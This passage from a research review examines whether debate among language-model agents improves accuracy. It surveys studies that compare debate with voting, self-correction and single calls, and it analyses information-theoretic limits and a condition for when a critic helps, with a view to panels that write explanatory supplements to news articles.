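Under the martingale model, the agents' average accuracy should stay level from round to round. Choi and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, and for most subjects it moved by only a point or two. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%. If the 54.0% was measured after the agents had read one another's answers, a single exchange caused most of the drop, and a model in which gains and losses cancel doesn't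 describe it. The data are better evidence that debate brought little benefit than that it was neutral.

The way answers are extracted for scoring could also reverse the result. Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a standard format so that a program could find it reliably. On school mathematics, voting then beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method of an earlier debate study, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some reported gains from debate may therefore come from answers that are easier for a program to read.

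### From choosing an answer to writing a text

The martingale describes agents that choose between rival answers, but a supplement can combine them. For example, the law agent's point about the date of import and the farming agent's point about crop yields both belong in the text. Choi and colleagues suggest extending their model to free text by grouping similar responses and counting the groups, but this still treats the groups as rival answers.

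Their own test on free text found little change from debate. Agents summarised news articles in three sentences, scored by word overlap with a reference summary. The best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after one, two and three rounds of debate scored 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283. Word overlap is a poor measure of clarity, so this is weak evidence about explanations.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, found clearer gains from debate on open-ended writing. They argue that the martingale result doesn't apply there because the possible responses are unlimited and quality varies by degree. On generating scientific ideas, an AI judge gave debate among five copies of a small Qwen model 74.0, compared with 69.7 for self-revision and 67.2 for the best of five independent drafts. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on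 81% of 120 pairs of texts.

However, five agents that draft and then revise twice write fifteen texts, so the baseline of choosing among five drafts had a smaller budget. Part of the gain could come from the ten extra texts. Agents with different professional roles started out more varied than identical agents, but they became alike about as quickly, and their texts scored about the same.

### What messages can add to the source

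Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that a single agent with the full context can do at least as well as agents that pass messages, when both have the same budget for reasoning. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that other agents write after reading *C*. The *mutual information* *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Since the messages come from *C* alone, the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem, gives

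*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the source does, because someone with the source could write the same messages, read them and draw the same conclusion. The best possible reader of the source therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of the messages.

A real model can miss things that the best possible reader would not. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, so a message that gives them as 89 × 97 adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it still helps a reader who can't factor the number. Similarly, the tariff article contains the fact that the charge depends on the date of import, but a model may overlook what this means for the February delivery until a question points to it. The theorem rules out new information from discussion, but leaves open whether discussion helps a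 model use the information it has. A single agent can also write itself helpful messages and questions, which is why Tran and Kiela compare systems with equal reasoning budgets.

The theorem also gives a reason to expect losses. In MADES, the agents can still read the article while they talk, so they don't lose any of its information during the discussion. Information can be lost in the final step, which writes the supplement from the record of the discussion. This may be why the World Bank supplement's paragraph on subsidies omits agriculture, which the finance agent had mentioned in its first reading. A synthesiser that reads the article as well as the record can recover such points.

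According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the argument holds only if the total reasoning budget is fixed and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela tested the second condition by corrupting the text that a small Qwen model read. The single agent did better than a chain of agents that split the question into steps when 30% of the words were replaced at random, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to ordinary reading, the chain never did better than the single agent.

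Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe the same trade-off in a formula. When one agent passes another a short message instead of its full context, the gain is

*H*(*C* | *M*) − *β* × [*I*(*Y*; *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *M*)].

The first term is the amount of material the message leaves out, which the next agent doesn't have to read. The expression in square brackets is the useful information the message loses. The weight *β* is larger for stronger models because they handle long contexts better and so gain less from short ones. Yu and colleagues do not measure *β* directly, so the formula predicts how the gain varies across models but not its exact size.

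The pattern appeared in most of their 18 comparisons. On simulated household tasks, where the next agent needs only an object's location, messages beat a shared context by 19 points for the weakest model and 2 for the strongest. On travel plans that had to satisfy constraints across the whole trip, messages beat a shared context by 2 points for the weakest model but trailed it by 23 for the strongest. Both systems had to follow the same division into subtasks. On the household tasks, the strongest model scored higher still when it worked alone without that division, at 90.3% against 89.5%.

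A news article is short enough for a current model to read all at once, so neither long nor corrupted context gives a panel much advantage. The argument weakens if the agents use different models, because a second model's messages can draw on things the first never learned. It also weakens if the agents can look things up. A law agent that finds the regulation adds information that the article lacks, although a single agent could search for it too.

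### When criticism removes more errors than it adds

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, derive a condition for criticism to improve a text. A writer produces items, such as the statements in a supplement, and a critic judges each one. Three probabilities matter:

- *p*<sub>g</sub> is the writer's accuracy, the share of items that are right before any criticism.
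- *p*<sub>c</sub> is the critic's accuracy, the share of items it judges correctly.
- *p*<sub>f</sub> is the chance that the writer fixes an error once the critic has caught it. Parmar and colleagues call this the repair probability.

Each item then falls into one of four cases.

| Item before criticism | Critic's judgement | Probability | Item afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | *p*<sub>g</sub> × *p*<sub>c</sub> | Right |
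| Right | Mistaken | *p*<sub>g</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>) | Wrong |
| Wrong | Correct | (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>) × *p*<sub>c</sub> | Right with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> |
| Wrong | Mistaken | (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>) | Wrong |

Criticism helps when it rescues more items than it ruins:

(1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>) × *p*<sub>c</sub> × *p*<sub>f</sub> > *p*<sub>g</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>).

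Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>) gives the *debate benefit condition*:

*p*<sub>f</sub> × *p*<sub>c</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>) > *p*<sub>g</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>).

Suppose 80% of the writer's statements are right, and the writer fixes 80% of the errors the critic catches but also makes wrong every right statement the critic mistakenly flags. With a critic that is 70% accurate, discussion corrects 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 11.2% of the statements and makes 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% wrong, a net loss of 12.8 percentage points. With a critic that is 90% accurate, it corrects 14.4% and makes 8% wrong, a net gain of 6.4 points. Discussion breaks even when the critic is about 83% accurate.

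If the critic is only as accurate as the writer, the condition reduces to *p*<sub>f</sub> > 1, which is impossible. Using a copy of the writer as the critic therefore helps only if the model judges statements more accurately than it writes them. More accurate writers also need more accurate critics. If the writer is 95% accurate and the chance of fixing errors stays the same, the critic must judge about 96% of statements correctly.

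The condition makes simplifying assumptions that can change whether it predicts a gain or a loss. It assumes the critic is equally accurate on right and wrong items, but a cautious critic may miss many errors and rarely object to anything correct. In the example above, a critic that catches 70% of errors and objects to only 5% of correct statements would gain 7.2 points. The condition also assumes that a mistaken objection always ruins a correct item. If the writer ignores some objections, regardless of whether they are good or bad, the effect shrinks but keeps its sign.

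### The test on data cleaning

Parmar and colleagues at Meta tested criticism between agents on cleaning data tables. One agent proposed an output, and a second challenged it for up to three rounds. In *error detection*, the agents had to find the faulty cells in a table. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cells that are faulty with the share of faulty cells that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In *workflow generation*, the agents wrote a sequence of cleaning steps, and the score was the share of steps that referred to columns that exist.

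| Model | Error detection, F1, alone | With critic | Workflow generation, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.465 | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.078 | 0.388 | 79.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.150 | 0.226 | 91.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.145 | 0.219 | 80.0% | 64.5% |

Error detection improved for all four models, but Gemini's gain was mostly an artefact. Working alone, Gemini scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because the scoring program couldn't read its output. Stricter formatting instructions raised its solo score to 0.374 and shrank the gain from criticism to 0.014. For Claude, extra attempts don't explain the gain, since a vote over five independent attempts scored 0.176, slightly below one attempt. But the vote used fewer than half as many tokens as the debate, so the comparison doesn't control for token use.

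All four models scored lower on workflow generation with a critic, by 1.6 to 15.5 points, but no single drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The score also doesn't measure the accuracy of the cleaned data. That was checked only for Claude, and it hardly changed.

The transcripts suggest that criticism hurt because the writer accepted objections that were wrong. In one set of 50 tasks, Claude as the writer agreed with 95% of the critic's points, and 52% of the steps added during the debate addressed problems that didn't exist. A critic that could run code on the table did better because it could check its objections before making them. In a later comparison on 84 tasks, Claude scored 81.4% alone, 74.3% with a text-only critic and 81.7% with a critic that ran code. When the writer also accepted only objections that cited specific evidence in the data,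 the score rose to 86.7%, a statistically significant gain of 5.3 points over Claude alone.

Claude checking its own work with the same code tool scored 80.1%. Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, but the self-checking version lacked the rule about evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second agent.

They also report that the condition correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all their task types and produced no false positives in 19 published comparisons. This test is weaker than it sounds because, for most tasks, they labelled the critic's accuracy "high" or "low" instead of measuring it, and assigned rough values to the chance of a fix. For error detection, they estimated the critic's accuracy from the precision of the debate's final output, which is part of the result they wanted to predict. Finding a single faulty cell had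 favourable values but showed no gain. The formula is more useful for working out what a critic has to achieve than for predicting results.

### The condition applied to explanations

Criticism also helped on tasks other than finding errors. When Claude had to repair faulty cells, a critic raised its F1 score from 0.206 to 0.467. A repaired cell is new content, but the critic can check it against the rest of the table. For a supplement, we therefore need to ask which of its statements a critic can check.

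Some claims in an explanation are easy to check. If the writer gives the wrong cut-off date for the carbon charge, a critic can use the article to find and correct the error. But a critic checking a statement about supply contracts has only the same general knowledge as the writer, unless it has another source.

Clarity is even harder to check. If the critic objects that farmers won't understand "certificates", it is guessing how readers will react, and nothing in the article can confirm the guess. If the writer replaces the word with a longer description, the critic can't verify that the new wording is better either. Both the critic's accuracy and the chance of a fix are then unknown, and the only direct way to measure them is to test how well readers understand each version.

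The condition can overstate the damage that discussion does to explanations. It counts a rewrite prompted by a needless objection as damage, but a correct sentence has many correct paraphrases, so the rewrite may be harmless. The condition also covers only items the writer has already produced, whereas the main purpose of a panel is to find what is missing. An added paragraph may fill a real gap, or it may answer a question no reader would ask and so lengthen the text without making any statement in it wrong.

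The critic's instructions affect how many additions there are. In the data-cleaning tests, a critic told to challenge every claim raised 23.5 points per task, and one told to check facts raised 2.9. Accepting only objections that cite evidence improved workflow generation, and the same rule would suit the factual statements in a supplement. But it would also discard good objections about clarity, because no passage in an article can prove that a farmer will misread it.

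## Accuracy experiments on questions with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested discussion on questions with one correct answer, such as arithmetic, school maths problems and multiple-choice exams. A program can mark thousands of these answers, which makes it practical to compare a panel with a single model given the same amount of computation. The results bear on one of the three meanings of "helps", whether a text is more correct. Such a test could catch a supplement that gives the wrong cut-off date for the carbon charge, but not one that farmers can't follow or that answers a question no farmer would ask.

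### Early gains over weak baselines

Du and colleagues tested debate among three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, debate scored 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among copies and 67.0% for a single answer. On school maths problems, the scores in the same order were 85.0%, 81.0% and 77.0%. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so debate's lead over the vote in school maths could be chance. The debate produced six answers, while the vote apparently used three. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions from academic and professional subjects, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer 63.9%, but majority voting was not tested.

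*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* tested models on 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, a circle that rolls once around another circle with three times its radius turns four times, but the tempting answer is three. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote, and 37.0% with two opposed debaters and a judge. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone, so switching to a stronger model helped more than debating.

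In the same study, professional translators rated English translations of Chinese sentences that are misleading when translated literally, such as one that seems to be about eating up an enemy division. For sentences with an ambiguous word, debate raised GPT-3.5's average rating from 3.14 to 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for self-revision and 3.41 for GPT-4 alone. Where the ambiguity depended on context, debate raised the rating by only 0.10.

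In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues measured how much of such gains a better prompt could produce. On three sets of questions covering common sense, school maths and logic, with no worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 alone averaged 67.4% and a debate among three copies averaged 71.7%. Adding one worked example raised the single model's average to 75.6%, about twice the gain from debate. With the same example, the best of four discussion set-ups averaged 74.5%.

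### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

By 2025 there were many debate methods, and most of their inventors had tested them on different questions. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five of them on the same nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each method used about six calls to one of four models. The baseline was a single call that included the instruction "Let's think step by step".

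The table shows how often each method did significantly better or worse than that one call, across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Society of Minds is Du and colleagues' method, and Multi-Persona has two opposed debaters and a judge.

| Method | Better than one call | No clear difference | Worse than one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Multi-Persona | 0 | 8 | 28 |
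| Exchange-of-Thoughts | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| ChatEval | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse | 5 | 14 | 17 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a plain request in 34 of 45 comparisons, which is consistent with the early papers. But asking the model to reason step by step was enough on its own to raise its MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7%, while the five debate methods scored between 67.9% and 80.4%. Self-consistency scored 82.1% and was the best method on most benchmarks where it could be used.

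The clearest gain from using a panel came on a programming benchmark, where AgentVerse scored 85.6% and a single call scored 78.1%, both with GPT-4o-mini. AgentVerse's agents can run the programs they write and see the results. The critic that improved data cleaning in the experiments at Meta had the same advantage.

Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing models in a debate. They tested this by picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random to write each message. With this mix, Society of Minds averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when all the agents were GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when all were Llama. The mixed debate also beat the 72.5% average of the two models each working alone step by step, but it did no better than GPT-4o-mini working that way, which averaged 77.0%.

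### Nine debated answers against nine independent ones

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave debate and its baseline the same number of answers per question. They used 23 models with freely downloadable weights, most of them small. In the main test, three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. The baseline was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Every method answered the same 100 questions per task, and the table shows average accuracy over the 23 models.

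| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks with room for improvement. It tied with voting on three tasks and did worse than voting on common sense. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debating agents also had to read one another's messages, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Even a tie therefore counts against discussion.

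The study also shows that a technical setting can easily create a difference of a few points. At first, debate scored 1.84 points lower than the vote. Some models write very long chains of reasoning, and after two rounds the transcript filled their *context window*, the most text a model can handle at once. These models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

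On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a different setting, the limit on output length, favoured debate. The limit cut off some models' reasoning, which hurt the independent answers more because debating agents could use what others had already worked out. Debate led by 3.2 points before Ferreira and colleagues raised the limit and trailed by 0.6 afterwards.

They also compared debate among mixed models with a fairer baseline than the average of the models working alone: a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% and voting averaged 89.4%. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more, but this happened more often with voting than with debate. Mixing models therefore helps, but voting gives the same benefit without any discussion. Debate had a significant lead in only one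 of 20 combinations of team type and task, which could easily be luck with that many comparisons.

The personas in the last column are eccentric characters, such as a medieval cartographer or a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Teams of very different personas scored 2.1 to 4.4 points below a debate without personas where the difference was statistically significant. Teams of three nearly identical personas lost more, 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three tasks with room for improvement, so clashing viewpoints don't explain the loss. Playing any character seems to make a small model less accurate, and stronger models lost less. Ferreira and colleagues didn't match the characters' expertise to the questions, so the result is weak evidence about a finance agent that reads financial news.

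### One long call against a panel

Voting can't produce a supplement, so a single model call that reasons for longer is a more relevant comparison for a panel that explains texts.

Tran and Kiela compared a single call with five panel designs on *multi-hop* questions, which require a chain of facts (for example, which river flows through the birthplace of a certain museum's architect). The single call and each panel had the same limit on reasoning tokens. The panel designs were a debate, the four independent roles with an aggregator, a chain of agents that each took one step, agents that worked on separate parts, and several attempts from which a judge chose. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions for three of the six token limits tested.

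| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single call | Debate | Four roles and an aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models produced hardly any useful reasoning in any design. From 500 tokens upwards, the single call was the best system or statistically tied with the best for almost every model and set of questions. Panels caught up as the limit rose, because extra tokens soon stopped helping the single call. When the text was heavily corrupted, however, the chain of agents overtook the single call. The limit only caps token use, and the single call usually used fewer tokens than the panels.

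Debate looked best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison. On the harder set of questions with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single call scored 41.9%. The single call reached 45.5% when the prompt told the model to identify ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. Most of the apparent benefit of a second agent therefore came from an instruction that one model could follow alone.

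The single call and the chain made different kinds of errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the chain was right on 72 questions, and only the single call was right on 124. On the 72, the chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and the correct answer had often never come up in the single call. On the 124, the chain's reasoning had drifted from the question. Drifting is a fault when only one answer counts, but it might be useful in a search for comprehension gaps, because a panel that covers more possibilities may find more things that could confuse a reader.

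*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested two small models on multi-hop questions and school maths, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens per question. Debate was the best method in only one of the four combinations of model and question type. This was Llama on multi-hop questions, where debate scored 43.7% and a vote over three answers scored 40.3%. Of the 300 questions, debate got 47 right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right. On school maths, Llama scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with debate.

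Debate's advantage on the multi-hop questions came entirely from cases where the three independent answers all differed. On those 74 questions, the vote was right 16% of the time and debate 35%. On the others, debate did slightly worse than the vote. This fits the debate benefit condition, since a critic can do little harm to an answer that is probably already wrong. The second model showed the same pattern more weakly. For a supplement, this pattern suggests writing several independent drafts and discussing only the points on which they disagree. Hu and colleagues tried a similar rule, debating only when all three answers differed. It gained 1.3 and 1.7 points over the best single method for each model, but gains that small could be due to chance.

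### Results that favour panels

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, report that panels have an advantage at equal computation. They estimated the running time of each method, including the time for reading, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, self-consistency reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and *mixture-of-agents* 71.4%.

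In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer independently. Agents in the next layer each read all these answers and write an improved one, and this repeats until a final call combines the answers into one. This would also work for explanations, because the answers don't need to match. It resembles the baseline in which one model writes several drafts and then merges them, but with several rounds of merging. All the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, and none asked another a question, so any gain would not be evidence for separate roles or for questions between experts.

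Debate's gain is uncertain. It led self-consistency by 1.3 points, but each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Each score is also the best of several settings, and debate has more settings to try than a vote because both the number of agents and the number of rounds can vary. This gives debate more chances of a lucky high score. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents is more convincing because its scores kept rising with more computation.

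The same experiments suggest that spending money on a larger model helps more in the earlier layers, which write the drafts, than in the last call, which combines them. Replacing the 70B model with an 8B model (one with eight billion parameters) in the last call reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using the 8B model for all the agents in the earlier layers reduced it to 52.9%. The last call could not recover knowledge that the drafts lacked. No arrangement of 8B models did as well as one answer from the 70B model, even with more computation.

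A larger model isn't always better, though. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 27B model judged 156 claims correctly, 30 fewer than the 9B model from the same family. The larger model abstained far more often.

Extra computation also helped more on hard questions than on easy ones. Wunderlich and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points on questions the model usually got right and 9.0 points on those it usually got wrong. Many statements in a news supplement are easy for a strong model to get right, such as that making nitrogen fertiliser uses natural gas. A panel has fewer errors to correct in these statements than in answers to harder questions, such as who bears the cost of the February delivery.

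The February delivery raises a legal question, and discussion did well on legal questions in the tests in *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In these tests, an agent reads an article of Japanese law and decides whether a statement follows from it. For example, one article says that contracts made by an adult under guardianship can be cancelled, except for purchases of daily necessities, so the statement that a guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities is wrong. Three agents with automatically generated expert roles discussed each case and then either kept talking until they agreed (*consensus*) or took a *vote*. The table gives average accuracy over three years of test questions, 264 in all.

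| Model | One answer | Self-consistency | Discussion, consensus | Discussion, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Discussion improved accuracy for the two mid-ranked models, lowered it for the weakest and did not improve it for the strongest. This pattern is plausible, because a weak model is a poor critic and a strong one makes few errors for critics to find. But the evidence comes from four models, three of them from one family.

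The self-consistency baseline was also weak. It took a vote among only three answers, and Nguyen and colleagues set the model's *temperature*, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.1. At that setting the three answers are usually almost the same, so voting can correct very few errors. The discussions also used several times as much computation. The gains of about 4 to 8 points for the middle models show that discussion beats one or two quick attempts at a legal question, but not whether it beats nine varied attempts.

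### Voting, consensus and longer discussions

In the legal tests, consensus did better than voting for the two larger models and worse for the two 8B models. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found that the better rule also depends on the task. They compared four ways of voting and three levels of required agreement, using three expert agents running on Llama 3 8B. Consensus scored 1.3 to 4.9 points higher on three sets of knowledge questions, while voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on three reasoning tasks.

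Voting's advantage over consensus varied widely by task. It was 0.2 points on one reasoning task, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. On MuSR, a single answer scored 25.8%, consensus 28.4% and voting 54.8%. These mysteries normally offer two suspects, so a guess would be right half the time. Scores far below that suggest that many answers failed for reasons other than naming the wrong suspect, such as a format the scoring program couldn't read. On reading comprehension, voting did better than consensus when the text contained the answer, but worse when it didn't.

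Discussions also lasted longer under voting, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 under consensus, and agents could vote only after the third round. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of discussion length.

Several studies tested whether it is better to add agents or rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues varied each from one to ten on questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. Accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Nguyen and colleagues found the same on legal questions with Qwen3 8B. Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate did best with two rounds and four agents. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent gain from adding either.

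Ferreira and colleagues report the most detailed figures, for ten mixed teams. The teams averaged 84.6% accuracy when they voted on their first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two to four. Nearly all the improvement came from the first time the agents read one another's answers.

Accuracy also rose by up to 3.3 points when Kaesberg and colleagues had all agents write a draft before any of them saw another's, and by up to 7.4 points when they restricted what the agents could tell one another during the discussion. These results support MADES's choice to have each agent read the article alone first, and give little reason to expect its third round to improve correctness much. Explanations may need more exchanges than quiz questions, because an agent can ask a follow-up question only after it has read an answer.

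### Biographies, where the output is a text

Two of the studies asked for written text as well as answers. In one, Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of 524 computer scientists and checked them against reference facts for each person. Biographies written through debate scored 73.8%, compared with 66.0% for a single agent and 68.3% for self-revision. During debate, agents tended to drop details they disagreed on, such as a date or a university. That makes a biography more reliable, but it could also remove a detail the reader needs.

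Ferreira and colleagues repeated the task with 40 computer scientists but started from the claims in the generated text. AI judges classified each claim as supported by a reference article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify. The score was the share of claims that were supported, excluding those that were impossible to verify. A single biography scored 54.6%, debate 55.6%, and nine independent biographies together 64.6%. The researchers conclude that agents wrote less accurate biographies when they saw each other's than when they wrote independently.

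The 64.6% is the accuracy of the claims in nine separate texts. Nobody merged them into one biography, so the accuracy of a merged text is unknown. A supplement would need to be merged, and the synthesiser could drop or distort facts in doing so.

The score also leaves out most of what the agents wrote. Depending on the judge, 72% to 82% of all claims were impossible to verify because the reference articles were short. A supplement has the same problem whenever it adds general knowledge that the news article doesn't contain, as the law agent did when it mentioned supply contracts. Checking only against the article would miss errors in the material that the panel adds.

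Models can also raise their accuracy scores by leaving things out. One of the smallest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy for a single biography, at 87.3%, partly because models from its family declined to write about people they didn't know. A supplement to the tariff article could likewise get a perfect score by leaving out the February delivery. Scoring against a list of reference facts, as Du and colleagues did, would catch the omission only if the list contained the facts that farmers need. One list can serve every reader of a computer scientist's biography, but a lawyer, a farmer and a financier who read the same news article each need a different one.

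## Studies of what happens inside the discussions

A panel's accuracy can stay almost the same even when debate changes some of its answers. When three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 exam questions, the majority answer was right on 76.0% of them before the debate and on 75.5% afterwards. Five wrong majority answers had become right, and six right ones had become wrong. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) use this example to argue that researchers should count corrections and new errors separately.

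The transcript matters even more for a panel that writes explanations, because the synthesiser builds the supplement from the agents' questions and misunderstandings. A misunderstanding that drops out of the discussion may never reach the synthesiser.

### Right to wrong and wrong to right

Li and colleagues logged 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions. In each debate, three copies of a model answered the question and then discussed it for three rounds. In 253 debates, a correct majority became wrong. To test whether skipping debate would have been better, they replayed 6,525 of the debates and kept the first vote. This saved 251 correct majorities but lost 804 corrections of wrong majorities, so accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

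Debate clearly did better than the first vote, but the full debate used twelve answers and the first vote only three. Some of the corrections also replaced an arbitrary choice rather than a wrong majority, because the scoring program picked the alphabetically first answer when the agents gave three different ones.

How often a model changes its answers is a poor indicator of whether the changes are good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but when a majority of agents had the correct answer, Llama lost that majority 8.5% of the time and Sonnet 2.2%.

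In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on common sense, MMLU and school maths. Debate did worse than a vote on the agents' first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and task, including all ten on common sense. Across the transcripts, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

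As in the debate benefit condition, the balance depends on the starting point, because a panel that is mostly right has more right answers to lose. Let *v* be the chance that a right agent becomes wrong in a round, and *r* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right. If *v* is 10% and *r* is 20%, a panel that starts 50% right rises to 55%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. If these rates stayed the same, every panel would move towards *r* / (*r* + *v*), here 67%. The starting point can't explain all of the losses, though, because three copies of Mistral started at 44% on common sense and still fell to 39%.

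Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both rates in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a small model answered maths problems containing unusually large numbers and exam questions from hard MMLU subjects such as college physics. They then revised their answers over further rounds and voted. In the debate condition the agents read one another's reasoning, while in the *isolated self-correction* condition each agent saw only its own previous answer.

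| Model and task | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exams | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

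In Qwen's first row, agents fixed errors during discussion far more readily than they made them. A single call scored only 25.6% on these problems. Self-correction raised accuracy slightly more than debate did, so the agents didn't need one another to find their mistakes.

The worst case is Ministral on maths, where debate scored 20.7%, compared with 24.7% for a single call and 48.3% for self-correction. The cause is probably the limit on answer length. Each answer could be at most 350 tokens long and had to give its reasoning before the final result. Under debate, the ten agents wrote 3,384 tokens per question. If that figure covers one round, as the number of tokens they read suggests, the average answer was 338 tokens long, and many must have been cut off before the result. Under self-correction the average was 253. On the exam questions, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral lost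 14.8% of its right answers, compared with 70.0% on maths. Its agents also agreed with one another less during the maths debates than when they worked alone, which is the opposite of what conformity would produce.

In the other five rows, debate scored 1.7 to 6.0 points below self-correction. The gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three agents and found the opposite. Private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below debate when they counted ties as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, equal to the expected score from picking one of the tied answers at random, private revision scored between 1.6 points below debate and 0.4 points above it. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the agents agreeing and so breaking ties, which is necessary for answering a quiz but not for writing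 a supplement.

### How conformity produces early agreement

In the first round of discussion, each agent reads its own answer next to the others'. An agent that is alone in its answer sees two or more messages that agree with each other and disagree with it. Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to give up a right answer in this position, and less likely with each additional agent that agreed with it. Once the lone agent switches, the next round's messages contain no objection, so nothing prompts the agents to reconsider. Of the 253 right majorities lost in the MMLU-Pro debates, 149 went wrong in the first round.

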